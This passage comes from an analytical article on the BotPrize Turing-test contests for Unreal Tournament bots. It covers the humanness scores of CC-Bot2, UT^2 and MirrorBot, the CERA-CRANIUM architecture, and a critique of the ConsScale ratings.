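| The game's own bot | 40 of 113 | 35.4% |
| CC-Bot2 | 14 of 44 | 31.8% |
| UT^2 | 9 of 33 | 27.3% |
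| ICE-2010 | 7 of 30 | 23.3% |
| Discordia | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |
| w00t | 4 of 43 | 9.3% |

Schrum and colleagues give the tag counts for CC-Bot2 and UT^2, and the other counts can be calculated from the published percentages. Every person scored higher than every competing bot. The margins between the top bots were small, and two more "human" tags would have put UT^2 ahead of CC-Bot2. One judge gave CC-Bot2 seven of its 14 "human" tags, and the other judges together gave seven to each of the two bots.

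The judges were not very good at recognising people either. Five of the seven people scored below 50 percent, and the game's built-in bot scored about the same as the lowest of them. The judges' accuracy ranged from 55 to 79 percent. Some judges later admitted that they had sometimes posed as bots to mislead their rivals. In *Assessing Believability* (2012), Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues argue that judging while playing distorts the results, and that outside observers would be fairer for many games.

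### How the winning bot worked

CC-Bot2 runs on CERA-CRANIUM, which Arrabales modelled partly on global workspace theory. Conscious-Robots' *The awakening of conscious bots* (2010) explains the design. Many small programs run at the same time, each with one simple job, such as detecting an attack, avoiding an obstacle or choosing a weapon. They post their results to shared workspaces, where other programs combine them into more meaningful ones, such as "enemy x is attacking me". The top layer then picks a focus, such as an enemy's position, and the bot favours information and actions close to it. If the enemy is on the left, the bot favours shooting left over shooting right. The team still planned to add emotions, memory for past events and a model of the self.

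Arrabales and Muñoz call this attention mechanism the main difference between CC-Bot2 and the other entries. The contest cannot show that it caused the win, because nobody entered a version of CC-Bot2 without it. Arrabales Moreno made such a comparison with a simulated robot, which explored 0.19 square metres per second with reflexes alone and 0.36 when attention steered it towards open and unexplored areas.

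### The ConsScale ratings

Arrabales and colleagues placed CC-Bot2, UT^2 and ICE-2010 at level 2 because none of them had all seven level 3 skills. ICE-2010 had the highest CQS, 0.26. CC-Bot2 and UT^2 scored lower than that, but higher than the 0.18 of a purely reactive agent.

The bots differed more in their cognitive profiles. ICE-2010, from Ritsumeikan University in Japan, came closest to completing level 3 but scored lower on levels 4, 5 and 6. CC-Bot2 and UT^2 were stronger on those levels and had nearly identical profiles, although their makers built them very differently. UT^2 fought using neural networks that its makers had evolved over many generations, and replayed recorded human movements when it got stuck. All three scored low on the levels above 6.

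These profiles give a total for each level without naming the skills, but Arrabales Moreno names CC-Bot2's skills in his thesis. He credits the bot with reflexes, six of the seven level 3 skills and four skills from levels 4 and 5: learning by trial and error, keeping track of where objects are relative to its own body, pursuing several goals and reinforcement learning.

The 2012 rating must have used a different list of skills from the one in the thesis. With six level 3 skills, CC-Bot2 would have a CQS of at least 0.48, but it scored less than 0.26. Based on its score, ICE-2010 had at most five level 3 skills, and CC-Bot2 had fewer, so CC-Bot2 had at most four. CC-Bot2 also received some credit at level 6, where it has none in the thesis.

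The same group rated the same bot twice and got noticeably different profiles. A stricter view of learning could explain the lost skills. The adapted scale describes two level 3 skills, CS3,1 and CS3,2, as learning new behaviours, and the team listed learning among the features it still wanted to add. Without those two, CC-Bot2 would have exactly four. The gain at level 6 may come from the bot's ability to move in one direction while looking in another, which is close to the pattern for keeping an accurate map of the body.

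No independent rater checked the results. Arrabales and colleagues rated all three bots, including their own, and already knew how the judges had ranked them. The makers of UT^2 and ICE-2010 supplied information about their bots, so the ratings were based on more information than a simplified rating from a published description. However, the chapter does not describe any tests, so the ratings fall short of a standard evaluation.

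The team may also have rated a fourth bot, possibly Discordia. One caption in the chapter refers to four bots, and the acknowledgements thank Discordia's makers for information. Including Discordia would have been useful because it seemed much less human than CC-Bot2.

### Why the score and the judges disagreed

ICE-2010 has the highest CQS, but the judges ranked it third. Arrabales and colleagues therefore compared the judges' ranking with one based on each bot's average result at levels 3 to 6, and the two rankings agreed. They explained that the CQS's steep formula would distort the comparison.

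A bot with a higher CLS always has a higher CQS, so the steepness widens the gaps between bots but cannot put ICE-2010 first. A plain average changes the order because it drops the weights that make low levels count for more. The agreement with the judges therefore gives some support to the list of skills, but none to the way ConsScale combines them into a score.

Even that support is weak, because the two rankings of the three bots would match by chance one time in six if they were unrelated. CC-Bot2 and UT^2 also had such similar profiles that their relative order provides little evidence.

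Arrabales and colleagues also asked some of the judges which patterns on the ConsScale list they had looked for. Most of the answers were from levels 4, 5 and 6, and a few were from level 10. This would explain why the judges preferred CC-Bot2 and UT^2. However, the judges were choosing from a list the researchers had given them, and the combined profile includes any skill that even one judge mentioned.

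The chapter acknowledges an apparent contradiction between the CQS and human judgement, but argues that higher skills depend on lower ones even when an observer cannot see this. For example, a bot must be able to reason about itself before it can fully reason about what others know. The chapter therefore recommends aiming for level 3 and level 4 bots next.

The reply is plausible for pairs of skills like this one, but the ratings do not support a general rule that a bot should complete one level before starting the next. CC-Bot2 and UT^2 had fewer level 3 skills than ICE-2010 and still did better at levels 4 to 6. They may have had the level 3 skills that their higher ones needed, but the level totals do not show which skills a bot had. A better test would be to remove one lower skill from a bot and see whether its higher skills and its humanness rating get worse.

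### Two bots pass in 2012

In 2012, a newer version of UT^2 and a bot called MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, both passed. According to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), each had a humanness rating of 52 percent, while the human players averaged 40 percent.

These results rest on very few votes. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, report 23 judgements of MirrorBot and 27 of UT^2, so the bots passed with 12 and 14 "human" votes. Either bot would have failed if one of those votes had gone the other way. Both were still well ahead of the next bot, which got 36 percent "human" votes. MirrorBot won again in 2014, according to Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva in *Optimising Humanness*.

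Gizmodo's *How did this game bot score higher than humans* fairly objects that the judges had failed to recognise the real people. A bot that beats people on such a test has matched the judges' expectations of how a person plays, which may differ from how people actually play.

MirrorBot and UT^2 both copied some of their behaviour from people. Polceanu's paper *MirrorBot* presents copying other players as a way to seem more human. In TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test*, Polceanu explains that when the bot meets a player who does not seem to be attacking seriously, it copies that player's movements in real time. UT^2 now also used its recordings of human movement to explore the map, and it pretended to judge other players.

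These passes fit poorly with ConsScale's levels. In the adapted scale, one of the three level 10 skills (CS10,2) is passing a version of the Turing test for shooters, and BotPrize is listed as an example under the matching behavioural pattern. By that definition, both bots have a skill from level 10, Human-Like. But Arrabales and colleagues had rated the 2010 version of UT^2 at level 2. MirrorBot had no long-term memory, so it may have lacked the level 3 skills of choosing what to store and what to recall. If so, it would also be at level 2.

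A rater might also mistake MirrorBot's copying for learning by imitation, a level 8 skill. It does not qualify because the bot copies a player only while watching and keeps nothing afterwards.

The pass would hardly affect a low-level bot's rating. A bot with only reflexes and CS10,2 would stay at level 2, and its CQS would rise from 0.180 to 0.185. Arrabales meant the score to work this way, as it did with ELIZA's level 9 skill. However, Arrabales and colleagues also offer ConsScale as a measure of human-like behaviour in bots, and by that measure the two most convincing bots in the contest's first five years would get almost no credit.

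Arrabales Moreno had predicted in the thesis that a bot at around level 4 or 5 could in theory pass the game test, and that only a more demanding Turing test would require level 10. That suggests the adapted scale puts a BotPrize pass in the wrong place. If the 2012 bots were still at level 2, even the estimate of level 4 or 5 was too high. It would make more sense to keep CS10,2 for the conversational Turing test and report BotPrize results separately.

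### Winning the game

A bot can also be good at the game without seeming human or rating highly. In 2009, Arrabales and colleagues tested an earlier CERA-CRANIUM bot in ten deathmatches against three other bots, after two practice matches. Arrabales Moreno reports these average scores:

| Bot | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 19.2 |
| CERA-CRANIUM | 18.3 |
| Hybrid of Q-learning and an expert system | 11.3 |
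| Q-learning | 5.2 |

The rule-based bot got the most kills even though it could not learn. It could not get past level 2 of ConsScale, because level 3 requires an agent to learn new responses. The Q-learning bot came last, although it used a form of reinforcement learning, which is a level 5 skill in version 3 of the scale.

The CERA-CRANIUM bot almost won, but it did not qualify for the 2009 BotPrize final. It appears to be the Adaptive-Bot that Arrabales's website lists at level 3 with a CQS of 2.69. Its successor, CC-Bot2, won BotPrize a year later with a lower ConsScale rating, although the two ratings come from different versions of the scale.

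Playing too well can make a bot less convincing. Before the 2009 contest, Arrabales and colleagues wanted a bot of average ability, because they thought judges would be unlikely to mistake a very good or very bad one for a person. Schrum and colleagues suspected that UT^2 had lost in 2010 partly because it seemed too skilled. In the version that passed in 2012, they made the bot's aim depend on its speed and its distance from the target, so that it could not shoot with inhuman accuracy. Arrabales and colleagues acknowledge that ConsScale lacks a skill for making typical human mistakes.
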